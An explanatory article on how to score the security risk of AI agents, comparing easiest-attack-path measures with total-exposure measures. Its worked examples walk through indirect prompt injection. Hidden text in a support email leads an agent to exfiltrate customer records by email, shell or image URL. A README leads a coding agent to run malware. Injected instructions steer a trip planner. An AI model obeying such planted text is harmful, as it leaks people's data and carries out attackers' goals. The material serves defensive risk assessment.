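# Security risk metrics for AI agents: the easiest attack path and total exposure

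## What does a security risk metric for an AI agent measure?

A security risk metric for an AI agent measures how much harm attackers could do through the agent and how likely they are to succeed. Teams use these metrics to compare versions of an agent and to decide which weakness to fix first. One main kind of metric rates the agent by the easiest attack that would work, and the other adds up the exposure from every attack that could work. Both start from a description of the agent and of the ways an attacker could misuse it.

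An AI agent is a language model that plans and acts through tools. In their survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe agents as hybrids of ordinary software and AI models, typically with a model, a memory, a set of tools, and an environment that the tools reach. Some tools only fetch information, such as a file search or a database query. Others change something, for example by sending an email, writing a file or running a command. A programmer mostly fixes the order of steps in ordinary software in advance, but in the more flexible agents the model picks each next step based on the text it currently has. Anyone who can influence that text therefore has some chance of influencing the step.

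### How an email can steer an agent

A language model takes in text as a stream of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any text fetched from outside all arrive in the same stream, and there is no reliable way to mark some tokens as commands and others as data. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* traces prompt injection to this design. A prompt injection is text, often hidden in a document, email or web page, that the model obeys as if it were an instruction from its user. Kim and colleagues call the injection indirect when the attacker cannot reach the agent itself and instead plants the text in something the agent will later read.

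Suppose a small company runs an online booking service with an agent that reads and answers customer support email, can query the customer database, and reports to the developer through a chat app. (*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) works through a fuller version of this case on an open-source assistant.) A malicious customer emails about a booking and attaches a file. The visible part of the file is an ordinary complaint, but it also contains instructions that a human reader would not notice, perhaps in an HTML comment or in zero-width characters, which take up no room on the screen.

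The agent opens the file because its job is to handle support mail, and the hidden text joins the developer's instructions in the stream. If the model follows the hidden text, it uses the database tool to retrieve other customers' names and bookings. The results enter the stream, and another tool call sends them to the attacker. All of this can happen in a single turn of the agent, without anyone at the company approving a step. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda has already found roughly similar emails, phishing messages with hidden instructions aimed at AI assistants.

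The booking agent is vulnerable because it combines three properties that the researcher Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Removing any one of them would prevent this theft, but the agent must read customers' messages to answer them, and it can say little about their bookings without looking them up.

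Detectors and similar defences lower the chance that an injection works, but Van hamme and colleagues, drawing on earlier attack research, argue that they cannot eliminate it. This remaining risk is much of the reason a team needs a metric. The team has to ask how likely an attack is to succeed and what the agent could do for the attacker if it did.

### The attack as a tree

Security analysts often lay out a case like this as an attack tree, a kind of diagram that Bruce Schneier described in 1999. The harm stands at the top, and the branches below it show what an attacker has to achieve. For the booking company a small version looks like this:

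- Customer records reach the attacker. This requires both of the following (AND):
  - The attacker redirects the model, using hidden text in a support email.
  - The records leave the company, by any one of these routes (OR):
    - the agent emails them to the attacker;
    - the agent runs a shell command that uploads them to the attacker's server;
    - the agent writes them into the web address of an image in its chat message.

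In the image route, the image's address points to the attacker's server and contains the encoded customer records. When the message arrives, the developer's chat app automatically fetches the image to display it. This request sends the records to the attacker, even if the developer never clicks anything.

An objective is a step that must succeed for the harm to occur. The AND joins this attack's two objectives, redirecting the model and getting the data out. The attack fails if the model keeps following its proper instructions or has no way to send data out.

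An attack vector is one concrete way to carry out one step on a given system. The tree has four vectors, which are the support email and the three routes out. "Prompt injection" alone is too general to be a vector, because it names a technique but not the place in this company's system where the attacker would use it.

An attack path is a complete sequence from the attacker's entry to the harm. The tree contains three paths, since the one way in can combine with any of the three routes out. Adding one vector can add several paths. If the agent also browsed the web, for example, a malicious page could serve as a second way in, which would raise the number of paths from three to six.

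A control (or mitigation) is a security measure that blocks a vector or makes it harder to use. For example, the company could restrict which addresses the agent can email, but this would affect only the email route, not the shell command or the image. A control that made the model less likely to obey hidden text would affect all three paths, because each one requires redirecting the model.

The tree assumes some things, such as the agent's ability to read the whole customer database. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would class that as a predisposing condition, a standing feature of a system that makes harm more or less likely once an attack has begun. A tree can also be incomplete. An analyst who has never heard of the image trick will draw only two routes out, and any score computed from that tree will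 leave out the missing route.

### Likelihood and impact

NIST treats risk as typically a function of impact, which is the magnitude of the harm an event would cause, and the likelihood that the event will occur. For the booking company, impact includes the harm to customers from the disclosure and the regulatory consequences of leaking personal data. It does not depend on which of the three routes the records took.

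Likelihood is harder to estimate. In the process NIST describes, an organisation estimates how likely someone is to start the attack and how likely the attack, once started, is to cause harm, then combines the two. At the booking company, the first estimate depends on who writes to the support address and what they want. The second depends largely on how the agent is built and which controls are in place. Even if an agent is very easy to attack, the overall likelihood of harm can be low if nobody has a reason to attack it, but a company that publishes a support address and holds personal data probably should not rely on that.

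Assessors can express these estimates as probabilities or as ratings. Probabilities can be used meaningfully in arithmetic. Suppose the model follows the hidden text in 20 of 100 test emails, and the records then leak in half of those cases. The chance that one such email succeeds is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. A 10% chance per email is different from a 10% chance per year, because a customer whose first message fails can write again. NIST therefore asks assessors to tie likelihood to a specific time frame.

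A rating places the estimate in an ordered category such as low, moderate or high. Ratings are easier to give when nobody has run the tests, and easier to explain to whoever approves the budget. But multiplying "low" by "moderate" requires a table or rule that defines the result. Two experts may also mean different things by "moderate", and NIST warns that their results can differ significantly unless the assessment defines each level clearly or illustrates it with good examples.

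Attaching numbers to ratings does not turn them into probabilities. A score of 80 out of 100 does not mean an 80% chance of anything, or twice the risk of a 40. NIST calls such ratings semi-quantitative and gives the example of a scale up to 100 divided into five bins, including 36 to 70 and 71 to 85. Risks scored 70 and 71 fall into different bins even though the difference between them is insignificant, while 36 and 70 share a bin despite a significant difference. A team that sees only the bin labels would get both comparisons wrong.

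Probabilities, though, can look more exact than the evidence behind them. The 10% above depends on how good the test emails were, and a real attacker might write better ones. NIST cautions that risk assessments are often not precise instruments of measurement, and this applies whether the result is a word or a number.

### Why a list of threats does not set priorities

A team without time to draw attack trees might start from a published list, most obviously the Top 10 for Agentic Applications from OWASP (2025), an open community that publishes security guidance. More than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners contributed to the list. Its categories include agent goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, memory poisoning, insecure communication between agents, and rogue agents. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), who helped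 lead the project, illustrate most of the ten categories with a known incident or exploit and offer the list as a shared language for the field.

The list is a poor guide to what a team should fix first, because its categories describe kinds of problem and one attack can belong to several of them. The theft at the booking company is a goal hijack when the model starts pursuing the attacker's goal, and tool misuse when the database and email tools are used to carry it out. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides on the list, puts two similar attacks in different categories. In its goal hijack example, hidden text in an email makes an assistant send out past correspondence. In its tool misuse example, a crafted input leads an agent to send data out through tools it is allowed to use. According to Help Net Security, OWASP maps prompt injection to six of the ten categories. Knowing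 that goal hijack is first on the list does not help the company choose between restricting outgoing email and disabling images in chat.

A general ranking also has to cover the whole field. When OWASP (2026) updated the rankings in its companion list for language-model applications, it drew on contributions from hundreds of experts and research on thousands of real incidents. That is a reasonable basis for saying what tends to go wrong, but it doesn't show whether a particular agent can reach the internet from its shell or how much a leak would harm a particular company. For example, a firm with a single agent has little to fix under insecure communication between agents, however high that category ranks.

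Van hamme and colleagues make much the same complaint about the OWASP guides and a comparable NIST profile of generative AI risks. They say these documents mainly describe classes of issues and don't give companies a systematic way to trace those issues through a specific system and rank the fixes by business impact. The lists cannot do that job alone, and OWASP itself describes its agentic list as "a clear starting point". When Van hamme and colleagues draw their own trees, they consult such lists for techniques to consider, then keep only the vectors that exist in the system they are analyzing. The analyst who forgot the image trick might have caught it by using a list this way.

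### One harm, several vectors

Suppose the booking company has drawn its tree, judged the impact, and given each vector a likelihood. It still needs a rule for combining these into one score. The NIST guide does not supply one, and notes in a footnote that its risk model does not specify algorithms for combining values.

The choice of rule matters most at the OR. Two agents might differ only in how they can send data out. The first can use only email. The second can use email, the shell or an image address, and each route is as likely to work as the first agent's email route. An easiest-path measure, which some sources call weakest-link risk, gives both agents the same score because the second agent's best route is no better for an attacker than the first's. A total-exposure measure, which some sources call the full attack surface, gives the second agent a higher score because an attacker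 whose first route fails has two more to try, and the company has three routes to guard.

NIST faces a related problem with impact when an organisation combines several risks into one. The worst-case impact is generally an upper bound for the combined risk, but the total may exceed it when several risks materialise together or one materialises repeatedly. For likelihood, the company must decide within a single tree whether the score for a harm with several vectors should follow the easiest vector or accumulate over all of them.

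## How is risk scored from the easiest attack path?

An easiest-path measure scores the tree by the path that is best for the attacker. The analyst gives every vector a value, such as a likelihood or a cost, and works up from the bottom of the tree. At an OR node, the analyst keeps only the value that is best for the attacker, meaning the most likely or the cheapest. At an AND node, the attacker needs every step, so the analyst combines all the values. The value at the top of the tree is the score.

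Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer (2013), in *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, trace this method to a 1991 proposal by Weiss, who borrowed the diagrams from reliability engineering. The best-known version is Schneier's (1999), which *Attack Trees* illustrates with a safe. A thief can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or arrange for a faulty installation. Schneier assigns a cost to each method, then takes the cheapest child at an OR node and adds the children's costs at an AND node. In his example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person more, so that a bribe costs $80,000, the score rises by only $40,000, to $60,000, because the thief changes method. Schneier presumes that the thief would hire thugs to make threats instead.

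The same procedure works with likelihoods. Suppose the likelihood of a support email redirecting the model is still 20%, and that sending the records out then works 50% of the time by email, 40% by the image address and 30% by the shell. (These numbers are invented.) At the OR, the analyst keeps only the highest likelihood, 50%. At the AND, the analyst multiplies 20% by 50% to get a score of 10%.

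### Multiplying the steps or taking the lowest

Some methods take the minimum at an AND instead of multiplying, so a path is as likely as its least likely step. If two steps each have a likelihood of 0.5, the product is 0.25 and the minimum is 0.5.

Whether the product or the minimum is correct depends on why attempts fail. Suppose there are 100 attempts and each step succeeds half the time. If chance decides each step separately, about 50 attempts pass the first step and about 25 of those pass the second, so the product is correct. If skill decides everything, and half of the attackers can manage both steps while the other half can manage neither, the same 50 attempts pass both steps and the minimum is correct. The true figure can also be lower than either. If only short messages get past the company's filter and only long ones carry enough instructions to work the database tool, each step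 might succeed half the time without the two ever succeeding together. The combined likelihood can't be higher than the minimum, because every attempt that passes both steps must pass the harder one.

Multiplying is the better rule when the numbers are probabilities from tests. The product is exact if the analyst measured the later step only on attempts that had already passed the earlier one. If the analyst tested the two steps separately, multiplying the results assumes the steps are independent. Kordy and colleagues note that calculations with probabilities generally need an extra assumption of this kind, while calculations with simple costs do not.

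Ratings such as "low" and "moderate" can't be meaningfully multiplied, so the minimum suits them. A path with one "low" step and one "moderate" step is rated "low". On a scale of required skill, a higher number means a harder step, so the analyst instead takes the maximum at an AND, because an attacker who can manage the hardest step can manage the rest.

The choice can change which path comes out on top. A path with a single step of 0.4 beats a path with three steps of 0.6 under the product, since 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 is about 0.22. Under the minimum the three-step path wins, 0.6 to 0.4. For the booking agent, the minimum cannot separate the routes at all:

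| Route out | Likelihood after redirection | Path score, product | Path score, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| Image address | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| Shell | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.2 |

Redirecting the model is the least likely step on every path, so it alone determines the score. If the company made the email route somewhat harder, for example by lowering its likelihood from 0.5 to 0.3, the last column would not change.

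### When the shortcut up the tree is safe

Working upward means throwing away branches before anyone has computed a complete path. This is safe only if a discarded branch could never have become the winner later. In *Foundations of Attack Trees* (2005), Mauw and Oostdijk gave the general condition. Neither rule may depend on the order or grouping of the values, and the AND rule must distribute over the OR rule. For the booking agent this means that

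0.2 × max(0.5, 0.4, 0.3) = max(0.2 × 0.5, 0.2 × 0.4, 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.10.

On the left side, we pick the best route first and then multiply, while on the right side we score all three paths and then pick the best. The condition also holds if we take the cheapest alternative at an OR and add up the costs of the steps at an AND, or if we take the least skill at an OR and the most at an AND.

Working path by path and working up the tree give different answers for the cost of defending against every attack. Suppose stopping the injection costs 10 and closing each of the three routes out costs 4. Path by path, the cheapest defence is 4 each time, which totals 12. Going up the tree, the analyst adds the three routes to get 12, then chooses the cheaper option of stopping the injection for 10. So an analyst cannot swap defence costs into the same procedure and expect the result to mean the same thing.

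A different problem arises when one step appears in two places in the attack tree. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga give a small example in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2022). An attack has two requirements. Step A (cost 3) or step B (cost 2) meets the first, and step B or step C (cost 4) meets the second. An analyst working up the tree picks B for both requirements and counts its cost twice, for a total of 4. But an attacker needs to do B only once to meet both, so the attack actually costs 2.

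With likelihoods, the double count makes an attack look harder than it is. If B succeeds half the time and the attacker needs it only once, the correct figure is 0.5, but multiplying by B's likelihood twice gives 0.25. Taking the minimum instead of the product avoids the error, because repeating a value does not change the minimum. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give an algorithm that also handles shared steps correctly for the product, but they prove that the problem is hard in general and that the computation can become very slow on large trees.

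### Paths through a graph

A tree works well for a single harm with a modest number of steps. For larger systems, analysts often draw a graph whose nodes are states or components and whose arrows are steps an attacker could take between them. The easiest path is then the shortest path through the graph, and the result depends on how analysts define length.

If every arrow has length 1, the shortest path is the one with the fewest steps. If each arrow's length is the cost of that step, the shortest path is the cheapest attack. To use likelihoods, the analyst gives each arrow the length −log₂(p), where p is the probability that the step works. A step that works half the time has length 1, and a step that works a quarter of the time has length 2. Adding these lengths is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the shortest path is the one most likely to work. For the booking agent, the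 email path has length 3.32, the image path 3.64 and the shell path 4.06.

Two agents can have the same shortest path length but different numbers of paths of that length. One may have a single three-step path to disaster, while the other has nine. Counting the shortest paths distinguishes the two agents, but the count is meaningful only alongside the length. If a team closes an agent's only two-step path and the next shortest are five three-step paths, the count rises from one to five even though the agent is now harder to attack.

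Another version of the score is the lowest skill an attacker needs to succeed. Each path requires the skill of its hardest step, and the score is the lowest requirement among all the paths. Mauw and Oostdijk describe the equivalent calculation for trees. Suppose that, on a scale from 1 to 5, writing an injection that the model obeys takes skill 3, while sending the records out takes 1 by email, 2 by image and 4 by shell. The score is then 3, and an attacker with that skill can use either email or the image. A single scale is a simplification because, as Schneier points out, attackers differ in skill, access, money and willingness to take risks. An insider with little skill may have an easier path than an expert outside the company, which makes it unclear which of them is less capable. The company may therefore need a separate score for each kind of attacker it worries about.

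### Privilege-escalation distance

Recent work has adapted these ideas to agents. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a review of the attack surface of agents, proposes a metric called privilege-escalation distance, or PED. It starts from a graph G whose nodes are the stages of the agent's pipeline and whose arrows show which stage can influence which. U is the set of untrusted inputs, such as web pages and incoming email. Π is the set of privileged actions, such as running a shell command. Then

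PED = min dist_G(u, π), over all u in U and all π in Π,

where dist_G(u, π) is the number of arrows on the shortest directed path from u to π. A higher PED means that more barriers stand between the attacker's text and a dangerous action.

Dehghantanha describes a coding assistant that can browse the web and use a shell. A user asks it to find a popular Python project and set it up, but the project's README file contains an attacker's instruction to download and run a malicious program. In its simplest form, the path runs from the README to the model and then to the shell, so the PED is 2. Requiring a person to approve every shell command would add a stage and increase the distance to the shell to 3.

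PED needs no likelihoods, so a team can compute it from a diagram early in a design, when there is nothing to test. By default, though, every arrow counts the same, so a careful human review and a keyword filter that any competent attacker can get around each add 1. The number also depends on how finely the analyst divides the pipeline. Drawing the retrieval of the README as a separate stage, for example, gives the unprotected assistant a PED of 3. PED is therefore useful mainly for comparing designs that one team has drawn in the same way.

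Longer paths are not always harder for the attacker either. In one attack pattern from the same review, a pivot across tools, the attacker uses one tool to set up an attack through another. For example, code that the agent runs might write a file that misleads the agent when the agent later opens it. This adds steps, but each can look harmless on its own, which makes the attack harder to detect.

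PED also treats the graph as fixed for each deployment, so a team that gives its agent a new tool has to redraw the graph. Dehghantanha recommends reporting PED before launch together with the unsafe action rate, the share of test scenarios in which the agent does something its policy forbids. That pairing makes sense because the rate measures frequency, which a count of arrows does not. The review gives no PED values for real agents, so it is not yet clear whether agents with a higher PED are harder to attack.

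### ATAG: likelihoods along a path

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) takes a more quantitative approach. It is a framework for applications in which several agents pass work to one another, and it builds on MulVAL, a program that generates attack graphs by logical deduction. The analyst lists facts about the application, including its agents, the model each one runs on, where each one sends its output, and which protections are missing. Rules then determine what an attacker could achieve given those facts, and each achievement can serve as a condition for the next.

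The likelihoods come from a database of language model vulnerabilities that the team built for this purpose. It has 44 records covering 37 model versions, drawn from three papers and the team's own attacks. Each record describes an attack on a particular model version, the tools and permissions involved, and the success rate if the source reports one. In one recorded attack, a single malicious file in a knowledge base leads a version of Llama 3 to disclose information, with a 64% success rate.

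ATAG scores a graph by taking the product at an AND and the maximum at an OR. For each step, it multiplies the values of everything the step requires, including the score of any earlier goal it depends on, by a risk score stored with the rule. If several rules lead to the same goal, it keeps the highest score. The score of the final goal becomes the score of the path, and the program sorts the paths from most to least risky.

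Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on a trip planner made of three agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. One extracts the destination and dates from the user's request, the next researches the place on the web, and the last writes the itinerary. The attacker slips an instruction into the request to favour a certain travel blog. The first agent passes this on because nothing cleans its input, and the research agent visits the blog, where invisible text recommends a location of the attacker's choosing. The itinerary then sends the traveller there. ATAG's graph shows this as a chain of three goals, which are prompt injection in the first agent, excessive agency in the second and misinformation in the third. If the steps had likelihoods of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8, and the stored rule scores were all 1, the path would score 0.24. (These values are again invented, because the study gives no path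 scores for its applications.)

ATAG treats protections rather optimistically. Its rule for prompt injection applies only if the first agent lacks input sanitization, a check that cleans incoming text. Once the analyst records that the check is present, the whole path disappears from the graph. But Van hamme and colleagues argue that such defences generally make injection less likely without ruling it out. Giving that step a lower likelihood would therefore be more accurate than removing the path.

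The team's other application, an automated email responder, has the problem of shared steps. An orchestrating agent hands work to agents that fetch, categorize, prioritize and answer messages. The attacker first sends an email that gets the system to reveal its internal instructions, then another that gets it to send back details of sensitive messages. In the rules for this attack, the final data leak depends on the injection into the orchestrator both directly and through three chains of intermediate goals. Applied as written, the scoring rule would multiply the likelihood of that one injection into the result four times. If that likelihood were 0.5, the injection would contribute a factor of about 0.06. The factor should be 0.25 even if each of the attacker's two emails needed a separate success. The attack also requires a leak of the system's instructions, but the database record for that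 step has no success rate. Someone would have to supply a value before the program could score the path.

Gandhi and colleagues report that ATAG captured all the attacks they demonstrated. This is evidence that the graphs can represent such attacks, but the team wrote the rules with these scenarios in mind. No one has tested whether the top-ranked path is the one an attacker would find easiest.

### One way in is enough

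The main argument for all these measures is that an attacker has to succeed only once. Someone who wants the booking company's records gains nothing from taking them by three routes, and an intelligent attacker will look for the route that works best. On this view, a defence is only as good as its weakest point, so a score that also counts the strong points would be misleading.

Schneier uses the example of PGP, a program for encrypting email. An attacker can record the victim's keystrokes or tamper with the program on the victim's computer, and either is far easier than breaking the encryption. PGP users worried about whether their keys should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long, but a longer key makes neither of these attacks harder. An easiest-path score would therefore rightly stay the same.

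There is also a practical argument. An easiest-path score does not grow just because the analyst has been thorough. Suppose that the booking company's analyst lists hidden text in HTML comments and hidden text in zero-width characters as two vectors instead of one. If each works 20% of the time, the score is still 10%. A team that finds ten more weak vectors, all harder to use than the email route, also sees no change. So nobody has a reason to stop looking for fear of a worse number, and two analysts who divide up the vectors differently can still agree on the score. (They can disagree about PED, where dividing up the steps along a path does change the result.)

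If the tree leaves out the easiest route, the score is too low. If the likelihoods are correct and the AND rule fits them, the score from an incomplete tree is a lower bound, because adding a path can raise the score but never lower it. Schneier advises giving the tree to someone else to extend, over several months if necessary.

### When a fix does not move the score

The same stability also hides real improvements. If the booking company disables the agent's shell, it removes a working route to its customers' data, but the score stays at 10% because the email route sets it. Even closing the email route completely lowers the score only to 8%, because the image route then sets it. A security team could spend months on useful repairs that barely change the score, and a manager who watched only the score might conclude that the work was pointless.

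Defenders of the measure can reply that the score should stay the same when the shell is disabled, because an attacker who was always going to use email is no worse off. The repair becomes useful later. If the company goes on to close the email and image routes, the score falls to zero with the shell already disabled, but only to 6% with the shell still available. Defenders can also point out that nobody has to report just one number. ATAG ranks all the paths it finds, and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues show how to compute the best several attacks instead of only the best one. Disabling the shell would remove the third entry from such a list.

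The reply is convincing if the attacker knows the best route and sticks to it. It is weaker if the attacker has to guess, or tries another route when one fails, because each extra route then adds to the chance of a leak. How real attackers behave is an empirical question.

It is also weaker when the company is unsure which route is easiest. If each figure came from 20 test runs, the difference between 50% for email and 40% for the image could easily be noise. In that case, closing the image route may well remove the route that was actually easiest, while the reported score stays at 10%.

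## How is exposure summed across all attack vectors?

A total-exposure measure counts every route that works, so closing one, such as a route through images, lowers the score even if it wasn't the easiest. However, "attack surface" or "total exposure" can mean a weighted count of the ways into and out of the system, the expected number of successful attacks, the expected loss, or the chance that at least one attack succeeds. These measures have different units, and a repair that greatly reduces one may barely change another.

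### Weighted counts of entry points

Michael Howard of Microsoft proposed an early weighted count for Windows. He listed features that attackers often used, such as open network sockets and enabled guest accounts, and weighted each by how likely attackers were to use it. Every instance of a feature added its weight to the total. Howard, Pincus and Wing used this method to compare seven versions of Windows. Windows Server 2003 had the smallest total, which was consistent with how the versions had withstood worms such as Code Red and Nimda. This result is modest support for the method, because the three set the weights from their own knowledge of Windows and probably knew each version's reputation.

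Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, describe trying the same method on Linux and finding no systematic way to choose the weights. They replaced the expert's list with a rule based on where data enters and leaves the system. The rule covers methods (operations in the system's code), channels (such as network connections) and data items (such as files). Each one that an attacker could use contributes its damage potential divided by the effort of using it, and the metric consists of three totals:

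attack surface = (Σ dᵢ/eᵢ over methods, Σ dᵢ/eᵢ over channels, Σ dᵢ/eᵢ over data items)

Here dᵢ is damage potential and eᵢ is effort. If the booking company rates its agent's shell tool at 6 for damage and 3 for effort, and the email tool at 4 and 1, the two tools add 2 + 4 = 6 to the first total. (These ratings are invented.)

A larger attack surface gives the same attacker more potential attacks, a result that Mobility Engineering's *A Formal Model of the Attack Surface of a Software System* lists as formally established. But more potential attacks don't necessarily make harm more likely. Manadhata and Wing use the metric only to compare similar systems, such as two versions of one product. Even then, the result can be mixed, because one version may have a smaller total for methods but a larger total for channels.

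They also keep the attack surface separate from code quality, so a system with a large surface may have few vulnerabilities. For an agent, this separation can miss improvements in the model. If the booking company switched to a model that almost never obeys hidden text, its security would improve greatly, but its tools and channels would stay the same. The attack surface would shrink only if the analyst raised the effort ratings to reflect the better model.

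### Likelihoods and losses

The other three totals start from likelihoods. Adding those of the booking agent's email, image and shell paths gives the expected number of successes if an attacker tries every path once:

expected successes = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ = 0.10 + 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.24

If 100 attackers each tried all three paths, the company should expect about 24 successful thefts. This holds even if the paths tend to succeed or fail together, because averages add either way. The sum is the expected number of thefts per attacker, not a probability, so it can exceed 1 when there are enough paths.

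Expected loss weights each likelihood by the loss Lᵢ that the attack would cause:

expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

If every theft costs the company $50,000, the expected loss is $12,000. If the shell also exposes payment records, raising the cost of that path to $200,000, the expected loss rises to $21,000, and the shell accounts for more than half of it despite being the least likely path. The formula adds the full loss from every successful attack, so its total is too high when a second theft of the same records does no further harm.

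The at-least-one probability avoids that problem by asking only whether anything gets through. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their separate chances of failing, so

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) = 1 − 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.94 ≈ 0.222

The result is a little below 0.24 because some attackers succeed by more than one path.

This calculation assumes that the attacker sends a separate email for each path, each with its own 20% chance of redirecting the model. An attacker could instead send one email that tells the model to try all three routes. The model then either follows the hidden text or doesn't, so the 20% applies only once and the chance of a leak is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7), or 15.8%. The analyst has to count the shared step of redirecting the model once for each attempt the attacker makes.

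### Between the easiest path and the sum

The at-least-one probability always lies between the largest single likelihood and the sum of the likelihoods. If N is the number of paths that succeed when an attacker tries them all, the proof takes two lines:

- P(N ≥ 1) ≥ max pᵢ, because whenever the easiest path succeeds, at least one path has succeeded.
- P(N ≥ 1) ≤ p₁ + … + pₙ, because the sum is the average value of N, and N is at least 1 whenever any path succeeds.

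The easiest-path score is a lower bound on the chance that an attacker who tries everything gets in, and the sum is an upper bound. Neither bound assumes independence. For the booking agent, the bounds are 10% and 24%, and the figures for one email (15.8%) and three emails (22.2%) both fall between them.

How much the choice of measure matters depends on how likelihood is distributed across the paths. With three independent paths, one at 50% and two at 1%, the probability that at least one succeeds is 51%, so the easiest-path score is a good estimate of total exposure. With 100 independent paths at 1% each, the easiest-path score is 1%, but an attacker who tries them all has a 63% chance of success. A team that knows only the number of paths and the likelihood of the easiest one can multiply the two to get an upper bound on the total.

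### AIVSS: adding up the properties of one agent

OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) includes a sum, but it does not sum across attack vectors. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 in March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. AIVSS starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard that rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10, and raises the rating according to what the agent around the flaw can do.

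The assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors: autonomy, tools, control by natural language, use of context, unpredictable behaviour, opacity, memory that persists, changes of identity, interaction with other agents, and self-modification. For tools, read-only access scores 0, a narrow set of permitted actions scores 0.5, and broad access to something like a cloud account scores 1. The formula is

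uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 if controls are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong.

In one of OWASP's worked cases, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. CVSS rates the flaw only 2.1, which is low, because it is hard to exploit and does little direct damage. The assistant scores 1 on language, context, unpredictability, opacity, persistence and self-modification, 0.5 on autonomy, and 0 on the rest, for a sum of 6.5. A demonstration exists, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or 4.98. With no mitigation, the final score is 7.1, which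 is high. Strong controls would lower it to 4.7, which is medium.

The ten factors describe the agent and the scenario, but each score applies to one vulnerability. If the booking agent gained another route for sending data out, the assessor would normally record a separate finding with its own score. OWASP tells assessors not to average these scores because they are only ordered ratings, and adding them would be just as unsound. A company that reports only its worst AIVSS finding is reporting something closer to an easiest-path measure, and its score would be the same whether it had one such finding or five.

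The uplift also pushes scores together. OWASP works through ten examples, all without mitigation. Under CVSS, three are critical, three high, three medium and one low. After the uplift, seven are critical and three are high. OWASP says to treat scores in the same band as equivalent when setting priorities, so a team with findings like these would have seven tied for top priority.

### Unsafe action rate and cost-exploit susceptibility

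The unsafe action rate from Dehghantanha, the share of test scenarios in which the agent breaks its policy, is an average, so it can fall when the agent becomes more exposed. If the company runs 100 tests on each of the booking agent's three paths and sees 10, 8 and 6 leaks, the rate is 24/300, or 8%. The company then adds a calendar tool, which opens a fourth path, and 100 tests on that path produce 2 leaks. The rate drops to 26/400, or 6.5%, even though the agent still has all its old weaknesses and a new one. The expected number of successes from one attack on each path rises from 0.24 to 0.26.

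Dehghantanha suggests running a fixed number of trials on each vector, which at least prevents a tester from improving the average by running more of the easy tests. The review also proposes blocking any release that raises the rate by more than two percentage points on any vector. This rule applies to each vector separately, so a good average cannot hide a large increase on one.

For repeated attempts, Dehghantanha recommends counting a test case as a success for the attacker if any of k runs succeeds. This measures the probability that the same attack works at least once in k tries. If an attack works 10% of the time, the probability that it succeeds at least once in ten independent runs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The result should be reported with k, because one run and ten runs give very different figures for the same agent.

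Cost-exploit susceptibility, another metric in the review, is an expected loss:

CES = E[c(a₁) + c(a₂) + … + c(a_T)]

Here a₁ to a_T are the actions the agent takes over T steps, c is the cost of an action, and E is the average over everything that can happen when the agent faces a given attacker strategy. This measure suits attacks that run up a bill, for example by trapping the agent in a loop of paid requests. The costs cover computing, storage, data transfer and calls to outside services, so they exclude harm to customers from a leak.

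CES sums over actions in time. Whether it also covers all the attack vectors depends on the attacker's strategy. If the strategy tries every vector, CES is a total over all of them, but if it uses only the most expensive loop, CES reflects that loop alone.

### Totals over an attack graph

Work on ordinary computer networks offers a total that does run over many paths. Herttuainen, Kuikka and Kaski (2025), in *Integrating Network and Attack Graphs for Service-Centric Impact Analysis*, start from a graph whose nodes are the states an attack can reach and whose arrows are exploits. The calculation follows the attack forward:

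1. The chance of a step is the chance that the attack has reached the step's starting state, times the likelihood that the exploit works.
2. The chance of reaching a state is the at-least-one probability over all the steps that lead into it.
3. The expected impact of a state is the sum, over those same steps, of each step's chance times its impact.
4. The cumulative expected impact at a state is its own expected impact plus that of every earlier state on any path to it.

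Exposure can also be summed for a single machine. One version adds up the expected impact on the machine itself, and others include the damage done on the way there or in the next step beyond it. In the example network, the administration server has one of the smallest totals for damage to itself but very high totals for damage on the way, because an attacker who gets that far has probably done a lot of damage already.

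The second and third steps calculate totals differently, which matters when several routes end in the same harm. For the booking agent, if any leak has an impact of 10 and the redirection has none, the third step gives 10 × (0.10 + 0.08 + 0.06) = 2.4. If a single email tries every route and a repeated leak adds no harm, the correct figure is 10 × 0.158, or about 1.6. The method counts the leak more than once. It also treats paths into a state as independent even when they share earlier steps.

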